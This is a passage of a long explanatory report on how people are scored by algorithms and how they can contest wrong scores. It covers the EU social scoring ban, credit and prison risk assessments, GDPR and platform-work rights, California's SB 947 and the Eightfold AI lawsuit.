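| A welfare agency estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media | The agency uses lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit |
| A life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank | A car insurer charges more because a tracking device shows speeding |
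| A town withdraws benefits over late library books and rubbish put out on the wrong day | A shopping site offers faster refunds to customers who rarely return things |
| A credit agency decides on a home loan using unrelated personal characteristics | A lender scores income, expenses and debts |

Much depends on what counts as "unrelated" data, and the Commission reads the word too narrowly in its own examples. It considers data on how refugees behaved in a camp relevant to their resettlement or employment, and accepts that officials may use it in those decisions. But whether somebody followed camp rules is weak evidence of whether they would make a good electrician. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines don't bind courts, so the Court of Justice could interpret the word differently. The Commission is right to put the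 burden of proof on the companies or agencies behind a system. When a regulator inspects it, they must show that their data are related to the purpose and that the treatment is proportionate.

Human rights groups want a wider ban. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a prohibition on all risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, including the kind of fraud scoring that the Commission allows. It argues that little published evidence shows such systems work, and that they target people for resembling past offenders. Using relevant data wouldn't remove either objection. A welfare agency that looks only at income and household size can still flag mostly innocent people if fraud is rare. A total ban would also have a drawback, because agencies would have to choose whom to check in some other way. Random checks would be fairer but would find less fraud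 than a profile that works, and relying on staff hunches might be worse than either.

### Has anyone enforced the ban?

Regulators have been able to enforce the ban on social scoring since 2 August 2025. FPF reported in 2026 that none had announced any action over social scoring, and that still appears to be true. Denmark's digital agency supervises this ban and several others, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis*. In September it announced that it had finished its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other areas (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Telemarketing is a more obvious place to look for another banned practice, reading workers' emotions, than for social scoring, and the German regulator uses call centres to illustrate that practice. In October,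 Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called incidents at AI companies the first test of the rules, which suggests that no regulator had already brought a major social scoring case.

A lack of cases could mean that companies have stopped scoring people or never started. It could also mean that nobody complains because people don't know a score has affected them.

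### A landlord and a star rating

Suppose Petra applies for a flat. The landlord uses AI software that ranks applicants by combining their rent history, their guest ratings on a holiday rental site and, for couriers, their customer ratings. Petra ranks last and doesn't get the flat.

The first two conditions clearly hold, since an AI system has classified her using several years of her behaviour. Losing the flat counts as worse treatment. Her courier rating comes from an unrelated setting, so the software is probably illegal if that rating played an important part in her ranking. The landlord may generally use her rent history, because it is related to renting a flat.

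The guest ratings are harder to judge. If a host complained that she broke a window and refused to pay, a landlord could fairly argue that this concerns how she treats other people's property, which isn't true of a complaint that she was unfriendly at breakfast. Software that uses only the average, say 4.1 stars out of 5, can't distinguish the two. Even a relevant complaint could lead to disproportionate treatment if she loses a home over one noisy weekend three years ago.

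Now suppose the landlord drops the software, looks up Petra's courier rating and rejects her because of it. The Commission treats users' ratings of a service as a collection of human opinions, which the ban does not cover unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate people. Article 5(1)(c) therefore no longer applies, even though Petra has lost the same flat because of the same irrelevant rating. Data protection law may still help her, because it restricts the use of personal data for an incompatible purpose. She would first have to find out what the landlord had looked at, and landlords rarely tell rejected applicants this.

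## What does it take to overturn a wrong score?

Even if a rejected tenant found out that the landlord had used her courier rating, she would still have to show that the decision was wrong. How she could do that depends on the kind of mistake, and some mistakes leave her with no evidence.

### One refused loan

Tomas, an invented borrower, earns €3,000 a month and pays €900 a month towards his debts. His bank's records put those payments at €1,350, or 45% of his income, because they still include the €450 instalments on a car he finished paying off in March. When he applies for a loan, the bank's model puts his chance of repaying at 62%, and the bank refuses anyone at 70% or below.

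The bank explains its refusal by telling Tomas that his debts take up too much of his income. It gives him recourse by telling him what to change. For example, it might write that it would have approved him with payments of €1,200 or less, so he needs to cut them by €150. To contest the refusal, he would send proof that the car loan is closed and ask for a new decision.

Recourse treats the bank's figure as correct. If Tomas follows the advice and uses his savings to clear a credit card, he may get the loan, but he will have paid for the bank's mistake, and the car loan will still be on file. The same advice could help him contest the refusal if he notices that his payments are already below €1,200. Computer scientists call a statement like the bank's a counterfactual explanation, because it describes what would have changed the outcome.

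### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define when someone like Tomas should win. Let *y* be 1 if he would repay and 0 if he wouldn't. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of repayment for people with his true details *x*, and let τ be the bank's threshold, here 0.7. Of these, the bank knows only τ. It uses a model's estimate, *p̂*, and the details on file, *x̃*, and approves him if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ.

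The refusal is normatively contestable if he would repay (*y* = 1). It is epistemically contestable if his true details justify a loan under the bank's own rule (*p*(*x*) > τ). A refusal can be contestable in one sense but not the other. If everything about an applicant points to default, but she would later win the lottery and repay, the refusal is normatively contestable but not epistemically, because nobody could have known she would repay. Both definitions are based on the bank's own standards, so they don't cover an argument that 70% is too strict.

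Common methods of explaining a model establish neither kind of error. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that €10 more income a month would have got her the loan. If €10 shouldn't matter, the model has made a mistake somewhere, but the mistake could be that it would approve an applicant with €10 more. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME, which estimates how each detail raised or lowered the result, and for Anchors, which finds combinations of details that nearly always lead to the same decision. At most, these methods show that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case, and most models make some errors of that kind.

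Three other kinds of evidence can do more to overturn a score. One is an incorrect detail on file, such as the car loan. If correcting it would change the model's output, the bank can reject the challenge only by doubting the model it relies on. To find such errors, people need to see the details on their file and test how a limited number of changes would affect the output.

Another is "overruling evidence", relevant facts that the model doesn't use, such as the drafts of a student accused of using AI. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that decisions based on more evidence are on average at least as good, provided the predictions make the best possible use of it. But the proof assumes that the decision-maker has the extra facts about everyone. Real applicants send only what helps them, so a bank should somewhat discount a favorable letter from an employer. The bank also has no tested formula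 for weighing the letter, so the applicant has to negotiate.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models, known as predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same data by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and 60 of them refuse Tomas while 40 approve him. If he deserves the loan, 60% of the models are wrong about him, and if he doesn't, 40% are, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues count this as a ground for reversal, but a 60–40 split is a better reason to review the decision than to approve him, since most of the models still favour refusal. Even if all 100 models agreed, that wouldn't prove much, because they would all treat the same closed car loan as open.

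### When the error lies outside the model

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more broadly, as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes asking for a review. They require only that the evidence be strong enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision.

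Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. Even if the model is flawless, the ratio could be wrong because of a clerical error, old data or a faulty formula. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to mention the ratio, so they recommend showing applicants their records and asking whether the records are correct.

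Tomas was lucky to learn about the car. The bank could have told him, just as truthfully, that it would have approved a smaller loan. Many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, so a bank that wants to avoid a dispute can choose one that gives the applicant little to contest. Huang and Grote therefore want people to query the model themselves, with a caseworker to help them choose the questions.

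The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or work out private information. But checking for discrimination can take many questions, because changing one characteristic at a time may not reveal it. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With five such characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

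Discrimination is also where the two accounts differ most. If race helped predict default, a refusal based partly on race could be correct in Freiesleben and colleagues' epistemic sense. They leave ethical objections to other researchers. Huang and Grote think that "you would have been approved if you were white" is enough to contest a refusal, even if race wasn't the main reason for it.

They also expect different things of the bank. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that it wants to lend to everyone who would repay, so good evidence should persuade it. Huang and Grote assume that it may prefer not to discover its own mistakes, and the way credit bureaus have handled disputes suggests that this assumption is right. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from their using different standards of proof. A suspicious counterfactual is too weak to overturn a refusal, but it can be a good reason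 to check the file.

### Four errors and what would prove them

| Error | Example | Proof | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | A default by another man with Tomas's name | Date of birth, past addresses | Tomas |
| Wrong fact | A closed car loan listed as open | The final loan statement | Tomas and the car lender |
| Wrong inference from a true fact | Petra's 140 metres taken as a false delivery | A better explanation, such as a photo of the side entrance | Petra, if the company tells her about the distance |
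| Wrong rule | A formula that counts some debts twice | A recalculation of many cases | The bank |

Documents can settle disputes over the first two rows. A wrong inference is harder to dispute because both sides accept the fact, so the reviewer has to decide which explanation of it is more likely.

A person may never notice that the rule used to score them is wrong. The Scottish Government's *Scoring error in the LS/CMI system* (2022) concerns an error discovered in January 2022 in software that scores prisoners' risk. A request published in the Scottish Government's *SPS correspondence* (2022) refers to prison service staff flagging the error. A prisoner could have checked every answer in their own file and found them all correct, because the fault was in the scoring.

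### Why predictions are the hardest to refute

Tomas can prove that he paid off a car, but not that he would repay a new loan. If nobody lends to him, he never gets to try. If another bank lends to him and he repays, the first bank can reply that it gave him a 62% chance of repaying. A true chance of 90% would make repayment only about one and a half times as likely, so a single repaid loan is weak evidence against the bank's figure.

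Repayment records from a hundred people with the same score could show that the score is wrong. If each person has a 62% chance of repaying, more than 72 will rarely repay, so 80 repayments would show that the estimate is too low. But the bank would have to lend to these people first, and it refuses everyone with that score. A single applicant can challenge only the facts and inferences behind a prediction, because testing the prediction itself takes an audit with access to many people's outcomes.

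### Do reviewers correct a score or copy it?

Many rules rely on a human to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable.

A 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues supports his first point. In it, 528 people chose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They were selecting candidates rather than hearing appeals, so a reviewer with new evidence might do better. AI reviewers have a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 corrected only about half as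 many errors when Kapetanovic and colleagues let it see the earlier verdict.

*Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by the probation inspectorate for England and Wales, raises the concern that heavy workloads will make officers more likely to defer to a score. Officers may also fear the consequences of departing from a high score. That fear is reasonable, because an officer who lowers a score may be blamed for a later crime, while nobody will trace the harm done by leaving a wrong score in place.

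Suppose a reviewer working alone would judge 80% of cases correctly, but copies the score seven times in ten. This reviewer corrects 24% of wrong scores (0.3 × 0.8) and spoils 6% of right ones (0.3 × 0.2). The result depends on which cases the reviewer sees:

| 1,000 cases reviewed | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, 10% of scores wrong | 24 | 54 |
| Appeals, 50% of scores wrong | 120 | 30 |
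| Appeals, reviewer decides before seeing the score | 400 | 100 |

Routine review does more harm than good here because the reviewer is less accurate than the system. Review on appeal works better because appealed scores are more often wrong, and it works best when the reviewer can't see the score. But hiding the score won't help if the reviewer works from the same faulty record. A reviewer who reads there that Tomas pays €1,350 a month will probably refuse him too.

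### What a success rate leaves out

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can challenge an online platform's moderation decisions before independent dispute bodies. The European Commission reported that these bodies handled about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. These disputes are a tiny fraction of the billions of moderation decisions that platforms make.

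The success rate of appeals doesn't show what share of all moderation decisions are wrong, because it also depends on who appeals. Suppose a delivery company suspends 10,000 couriers, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly suspended couriers appeal, and 1% of the others do, there will be 100 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer will uphold 53% of the appeals. Now suppose 5,000 of the suspensions are wrong, but the process is so discouraging that only 1% of the wrongly suspended couriers appeal, along with 0.9% of the others. There will be 50 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones, and the success rate will again be 53%.

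The same rate is therefore consistent with either 900 or 4,950 wrongly suspended couriers who never appealed. To find out which, the company would have to examine a random sample of the suspended couriers who didn't appeal. They may not have known that they could, or they may have needed a new job at once. Some prisoners may not appeal because they are afraid of making things worse.

### OASys: seven million assessments

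Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System, or OASys, since the early 2000s. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025), staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025 and 476,474 in a year. The database held 7,090,636 assessments, including unfinished ones, and one person may have several, though news reports have called these seven million risk scores.

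Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018), a guide for prisoners last updated in February 2026, explains how the assessment works. Staff interview the person, who also fills in a questionnaire. One formula uses age, gender and criminal history to estimate the chance of reoffending. Two others, for general and for violent reoffending, combine that result with factors that can change, such as drug use and attitudes. An error in the number of past offences can therefore distort all three scores. The assessment shapes the sentence plan and informs decisions on temporary release, moves to open prisons and parole.

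Sources disagree about whether OASys is AI. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, describes it as using machine learning in a 2025 report, *UK*. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues say it "does not incorporate AI" and combines structured assessment with statistical scoring. The distinction makes little difference to the prisoner, since either way staff enter answers, a formula turns them into scores, and other people act on the scores.

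Prisoners told Statewatch about three of the four kinds of error. Some said staff had attributed a co-defendant's details to them. Others found the wrong offence or too many offences on their files. Several Black and minority ethnic prisoners said assessors had labelled them as involved in gangs without evidence, and one got the label later because of the people he associated with in prison. A man serving a life sentence told a researcher, "I have become a construct of their imagination," and compared his file to a snowball that picks up more inaccurate entries with every turn.

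Another man challenged his risk score after staff raised it partway through his sentence. They accused him of "offence paralleling behaviour", a term for conduct that resembles the original crime. If his account is accurate, staff treated the challenge as evidence against him. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now runs a social enterprise, said staff often ignore objections unless the prisoner has strong legal support.

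These accounts come from people who were willing to speak to a campaigning organisation, so they don't show how common such errors are. But the basic mistakes they describe are easy to make and to check. For example, a court record would show whether an offence belonged to the prisoner or the co-defendant.

Prisoners have some ways to find and challenge errors. Staff should show them the assessment and give them a copy on request, although the prison can withhold "sensitive information", which might well include the source of a gang allegation. Prisoners can also complain, or ask for a new assessment if the last one is old. Someone with more than two years of a fixed sentence left should get a review at least every two years while the prison manages the case, and someone with no fixed release date should get one at least every three years. Someone with less than two years left has no general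 right to a review. Waiting for the next review is therefore a poor remedy for a wrong entry, even if the next assessor doesn't copy it.

### The ministry's reply

The ministry told Computer Weekly (*UK MoJ crime prediction algorithms raise serious concerns*) that staff verify information and follow detailed scoring guidance, that it revalidates the prediction tools, and that ethnicity isn't a direct predictor. It did not directly answer how it ensures accuracy across so many assessments. People dissatisfied with the outcome of a complaint can write to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman.

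Revalidation is a way to correct a faulty formula. An official evaluation that Statewatch quotes found that proven reoffending was significantly below the predicted rate, and that the predictions were less accurate for Asian, Black and mixed-race people than for white people. No prisoner could have discovered this from their own file. But a revalidated formula will still give a wrong score to someone whose file contains a co-defendant's offences.

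Some ratings are almost impossible to refute. Staff rate a prisoner's risk of serious harm as "high" if they see signs of it and believe that the event "could happen at any time". Ten years without such an event would not disprove that belief, so the prisoner can realistically dispute only the signs.

The scoring guidance is secret. The ministry argues that people who knew the exact criteria could adapt their answers to get lower scores, and ICO's *Ministry of Justice (MoJ)* (2025), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, upheld a refusal to release the guidance. The argument is sound for questions about attitudes, which depend partly on what the prisoner chooses to say, but much weaker for criminal history, which a prisoner's answers can't change. Secrecy also makes it hard for a prisoner to show that an assessor departed from the guidance.

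The ministry is more open about other parts of the system. It released a blank questionnaire, and Statewatch found a ministry spreadsheet with working versions of some of the formulas. A lawyer could enter a client's correct number of past offences and see how the score changes. Freiesleben and colleagues want everyone to be able to run this kind of test. The published version may not match the one now in use, and a prisoner without a lawyer is unlikely to know it exists.

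### The replacement

The ministry is building a successor, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS), and began piloting it in December 2024, aiming for a national rollout in 2026. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2025), a minister said only parts of it would start to roll out from March 2026. The UK government's list of completed work shows the sentence-planning part launched nationally in April. The government's published next steps, which run into 2027, don't mention the risk assessment.

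That part still seems to be under construction. In an August 2026 contract notice, *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project*, HMPPS seeks a supplier to build parts of the service that "will replace OASys as the main risk assessment". None of these announcements explains what will happen to the seven million existing assessments. If staff copy old entries into the new system without checking them, a gang label that a prisoner tried and failed to have removed from OASys could carry over to ARNS, where the date of entry might make it look new.

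## Which rights to see and challenge a score does the law give?

Five rights help people see and challenge a score: notice, access, explanation, correction and human review. Different laws grant them to different people, so a courier in Berlin and one in Los Angeles may have different rights against the same company. The rights are also often partial. Prisoners in England and Wales, for example, can get a copy of their risk assessment but not the scoring guidance.

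### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and have errors corrected. Article 22 also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously. An organisation may make these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

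This protection looks easy to avoid. Suppose Tomas's bank buys a score from a credit bureau, and an employee clicks "refuse" whenever the score is too low. The bank can say an employee made the decision, and the bureau can say it only supplied a number. SCHUFA took roughly the bureau's position when a rejected loan applicant asked how it had calculated a score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023, on the same day as its ruling on old insolvency records. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bureau's clients give the score "a determining role" in granting credit. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, since the bank doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score and the bureau doesn't grant loans. The German court that referred the case believed banks did rely on the score this heavily, but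 it still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

A rejected applicant can't tell whether the test is met, because that depends on how the bank uses its scores in general. If a bank refuses 98% of people below its cut-off, the score clearly determines the outcome. If another bank buys the same score but approves a third of the people below the cut-off after talking to them, the score probably doesn't.

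In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. This would make automation easier to justify, but people would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

### Notice

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22. Platform workers are due to get much more information under the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). By a worker's first working day, a platform must explain in plain language which data its systems use, which factors matter most, and on what grounds it suspends accounts or withholds pay. It must also tell applicants about any recruitment systems it uses before recruitment starts. The rules include systems that only support a decision,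 so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee formally approve the result.

Under such a rule, Petra would have known from the start that she could lose her account over a complaint combined with a distance from the map pin, and she might have photographed the side entrance.

American states are moving more cautiously. *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that since January 2026 Illinois employers have had to tell staff and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. The state proposed rules on what the notice must say, then withdrew them in June. A notice that said only "we use AI in hiring" would give an applicant nothing to check. From October 2027, Connecticut will require fuller notices, including the categories of data analysed, when the technology interacts directly with applicants or employees.

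California nearly went further with *SB 7* (2025), which would have required employers to warn workers 30 days before first using an automated system for employment decisions, describe its data sources and name whoever built it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. HR Dive reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to innocuous tools. His objection had some merit, because the bill covered decisions about schedules and tasks as well as dismissals, so a café that used an app to schedule shifts might have had to send notices.

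Its successor, SB 947, drops advance notice. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires a notice only when an employer has relied primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody. Employees receive the notice with the decision, so they cannot use it to correct a mistake beforehand.

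### Access

Under the GDPR a person can ask for a copy of their data, where the data came from and who received them, and should normally get an answer within a month. Opinions can count as personal data. In 2017 the Court of Justice decided the case of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who wanted to see his failed exam script. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. By the same reasoning, Leena could ask for the tutor's note that she "avoids hard questions".

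The text of SB 947 gives workers less access. An employee can request "a meaningful, objective description" of the data the system used about them, but only after a disciplinary decision or dismissal that relied primarily on the system. The vetoed SB 7 would have entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of data. In April, the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) was still considering a version of SB 947 that gave workers access to the data itself.

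The difference could decide a case. The phrase "delivery locations and customer complaints" describes the data behind Petra's flag but omits the 140 metres. A labour commissioner could reasonably say the description isn't meaningful without that figure, though the law is unclear on this.

California's privacy law lets people request and correct the data that larger businesses hold about them, including data about workers. From January 2027, new rules under the law will require more disclosure when software replaces human judgement in employment decisions. SB 947 leaves these rules in force.

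The European Union's Platform Work Directive also lets workers take their ratings and reviews with them, and a platform must send the records directly to another company if the worker asks. This helps a courier with 4.9 stars who wants to change apps, but it may hurt a courier who was wrongly flagged if new platforms start expecting every applicant to bring a record.

### Explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check had found that she might not pay. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit bureau that ran the check, wouldn't fully explain the result. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to know how the bureau had actually used her data to reach that result.

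The court said that neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. An acceptable explanation might say how much different data would have changed the result. Tomas's bank gave him this kind of counterfactual explanation, which doesn't replace seeing the file.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, which Austrian law generally accepted as a reason to refuse access. The court rejected this blanket exception. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, because a judge can check whether an explanation matches the real calculation without making the calculation public. But a person who wanted a phone contract has to start a case to get that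 check.

Regulators have begun to act on these rulings. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, and the company hadn't given them proper reasons when they asked. The same year, Austria's data protection authority ruled against a credit bureau whose score had led an energy supplier to turn away a customer.

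The European Union's directive gives couriers a better right to explanation. The right covers any decision that a system made or supported. For the most serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts.

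The notice in SB 947 tells the employee that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human corroborated the output, that the employer may not retaliate, and whom to contact. It doesn't include reasons, so an employee could read it and still not know what they had supposedly done.

### Correction

The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. While an organisation checks a disputed entry, the person can ask it to stop using the entry for most purposes. If the entry proves wrong, the organisation must tell everyone who received it about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Together these rules come close to ensuring that a correction reaches every place the error has spread.

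Correction rights work better for observations than for inferences. If a bank lists a closed car loan as open, it has to fix the entry. But Petra's company could answer that "suspected false delivery" is accurate, because it did suspect her. Similarly, the court in Nowak pointed out that an exam candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers afterwards, because the script accurately records what the candidate knew.

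In the United States, the strongest right to dispute a record comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but half a century of credit reporting has shown that this right can work poorly without enforcement. The Act also covers only "consumer reports" from a "consumer reporting agency", which excludes an employer's own file on its staff. A federal court in California is now considering whether an outside company's AI score of a job applicant is a consumer report.

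### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Eightfold AI sells software that helps large employers sort job applications. On 20 January 2026, two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company on behalf of everyone in their position. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed by their lawyers at Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", and that employers often discard low scorers before anyone reads their applications.

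It says that Eightfold builds a profile from sources that applicants never mention in their applications, such as social media, location data and internet activity. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the system allegedly labels people with terms like "team player" or "introvert". Neither plaintiff could see or dispute any of this.

The legal argument depends on two definitions. A consumer report is a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", among other things, and that serves as a factor in decisions on credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. If Eightfold and its scores meet these definitions,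 an employer would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and Eightfold would have to investigate disputes. The plaintiffs don't need to show that the scores are biased.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided, and that it doesn't scrape social media, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. In a July brief quoted by MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company called itself a software company that neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports. It described the Act as a lasting solution to "a different problem".

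Polenberg (2026), a business trial lawyer, agrees in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. He thinks the Act regulates whoever runs a reporting service, and that the maker of a tool is no more responsible for its output than a seller of database software is for what customers store. He argues that an AI tool produces a score only when an employer's system requests one, and that new duties for such tools should come from legislators.

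The point about asking is weak, because credit bureaus also produce reports when lenders ask for them. His question about who gathered the information is better. If an employer feeds only its own applications into Eightfold's software, the result looks like the employer's own work. The more information Eightfold adds from elsewhere, the more it resembles a credit bureau.

Eightfold's description leaves this open, since data "provided by our customers" could include data from employers other than the one hiring. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2024 guidance that using other employers' data to generate scores could bring a company under the Act. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but Epstein Becker Green point out that this didn't change the Act.

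Whether the Act applies may also depend on what the software does with the data. *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Fox Rothschild, argues that it is hard to call a tool a reporting agency if it only organises job titles and dates, but much easier if it rates "hireability" or cultural fit. On this view the Act would apply most clearly to inferences, the part of a profile that applicants are least able to check for themselves.

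Other critics doubt that the case would help applicants much. HRExaminer's *Why the Eightfold lawsuit matters and doesn't* says it is almost impossible to prove that someone missed out on a job because they couldn't correct a report, since another candidate may have been better. That difficulty would matter for a claim to lost wages, but the National Law Review notes that the Act provides fixed damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. With a million applicants in the class, even the minimum would come to $100 million.

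Plaintiffs in federal court must still show a concrete harm. In a 2021 case against TransUnion, which had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists, the US Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a third party claim damages for the inaccurate reports. Eightfold allegedly sent its scores to employers routinely, so the plaintiffs suing it are in a stronger position than most of the people TransUnion mislabeled.

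Eightfold moved the case from state to federal court and asked the court to dismiss it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green reviewed the case in September, and no decision has been reported since. At this stage she only has to decide whether Eightfold would have broken the law if the alleged facts are true. The court would examine what data Eightfold actually uses later, if the case continues.

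A similar defence has already failed at this stage under a different law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court in the same district let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that a screening company acts as the employers' agent, not just as a software supplier. That decision doesn't settle what counts as a consumer report.

Even if Kistler won on every point, she could dispute a wrong job title in her profile much more easily than a score of 2 out of 5, because the score is a prediction. An employer might also have to wait while hundreds of rejected applicants look at their reports, though it could send the reports automatically, and most applicants probably wouldn't dispute theirs.

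### Human review

Article 22 gives people a human reviewer after a computer has decided. Under the European Union's directive, only a person may suspend or close a platform worker's account in the first place, so the automatic suspension that Petra received would be illegal. Platforms must give the people who oversee an automated system the training and authority to override its decisions, and may not punish them for doing so. These rules partly address the worry about probation officers who fear departing from a high score, but a reviewer can still read the flag and agree with it.

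Petra could then ask for a review and should get a precise written answer within two weeks. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform has to correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or pay compensation if it can't. The deadline for correcting the decision can pass before the answer is due. If the platform suspends her on 1 June and receives her request on 10 June, it has until 24 June to reply, but it should have reversed an unlawful suspension by 15 June. The directive also doesn't expressly require reversal when a decision is merely mistaken, and a platform might argue that an honest misjudgement infringes nobody's rights.

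The right to this review excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. A tutor who sells lessons to parents through a platform may well be a business user.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR instead.

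SB 947 also bars an employer from disciplining or dismissing an employee based on an automated system alone. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must first corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use the output. This is stronger than SB 7, which required the reviewer to consider other relevant information but didn't specify what to do if that information contradicted the output.

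The law's weak point is how it defines corroboration. The reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. The law's examples of supporting information also include online customer reviews, so the complaint that led to a false flag might be used to confirm it. A reviewer at Petra's company could find a complaint and a flag in her file and honestly report that the complaint supports the flag.

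SB 947 also doesn't apply to hiring. SB 7 expressly covered independent contractors, but SB 947 refers only to employees, so many app couriers would probably have no rights under it. SB 947 provides no appeal after a decision. Lawmakers had already removed a right to appeal from SB 7 before passing it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of that bill. SB 947 names only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers.

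In the law's favour, once they show that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check costs $50 per dismissal, skipping it would save money if fewer than one violation in ten led to a penalty. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which may worry employers more. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the law because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called it "a breakthrough moment" but said much more remained to be done.

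### Duties that apply before anyone complains

All these rights depend on somebody using them. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, and that ban already applies. The Act also places duties on companies that build and use "high-risk" systems, whether or not anyone complains. These include most AI systems used for hiring, managing workers, judging creditworthiness, monitoring exams and deciding on public benefits.

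Developers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, document how the systems work, build in automatic logging, and design them so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must assign trained staff to oversee them, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Petra's company deleted her location data after three months. If the data were part of the system's logs, the Act might have required the company to keep them longer.

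Anyone seriously harmed by such a decision can also ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the Act gives them no right to have the decision changed.

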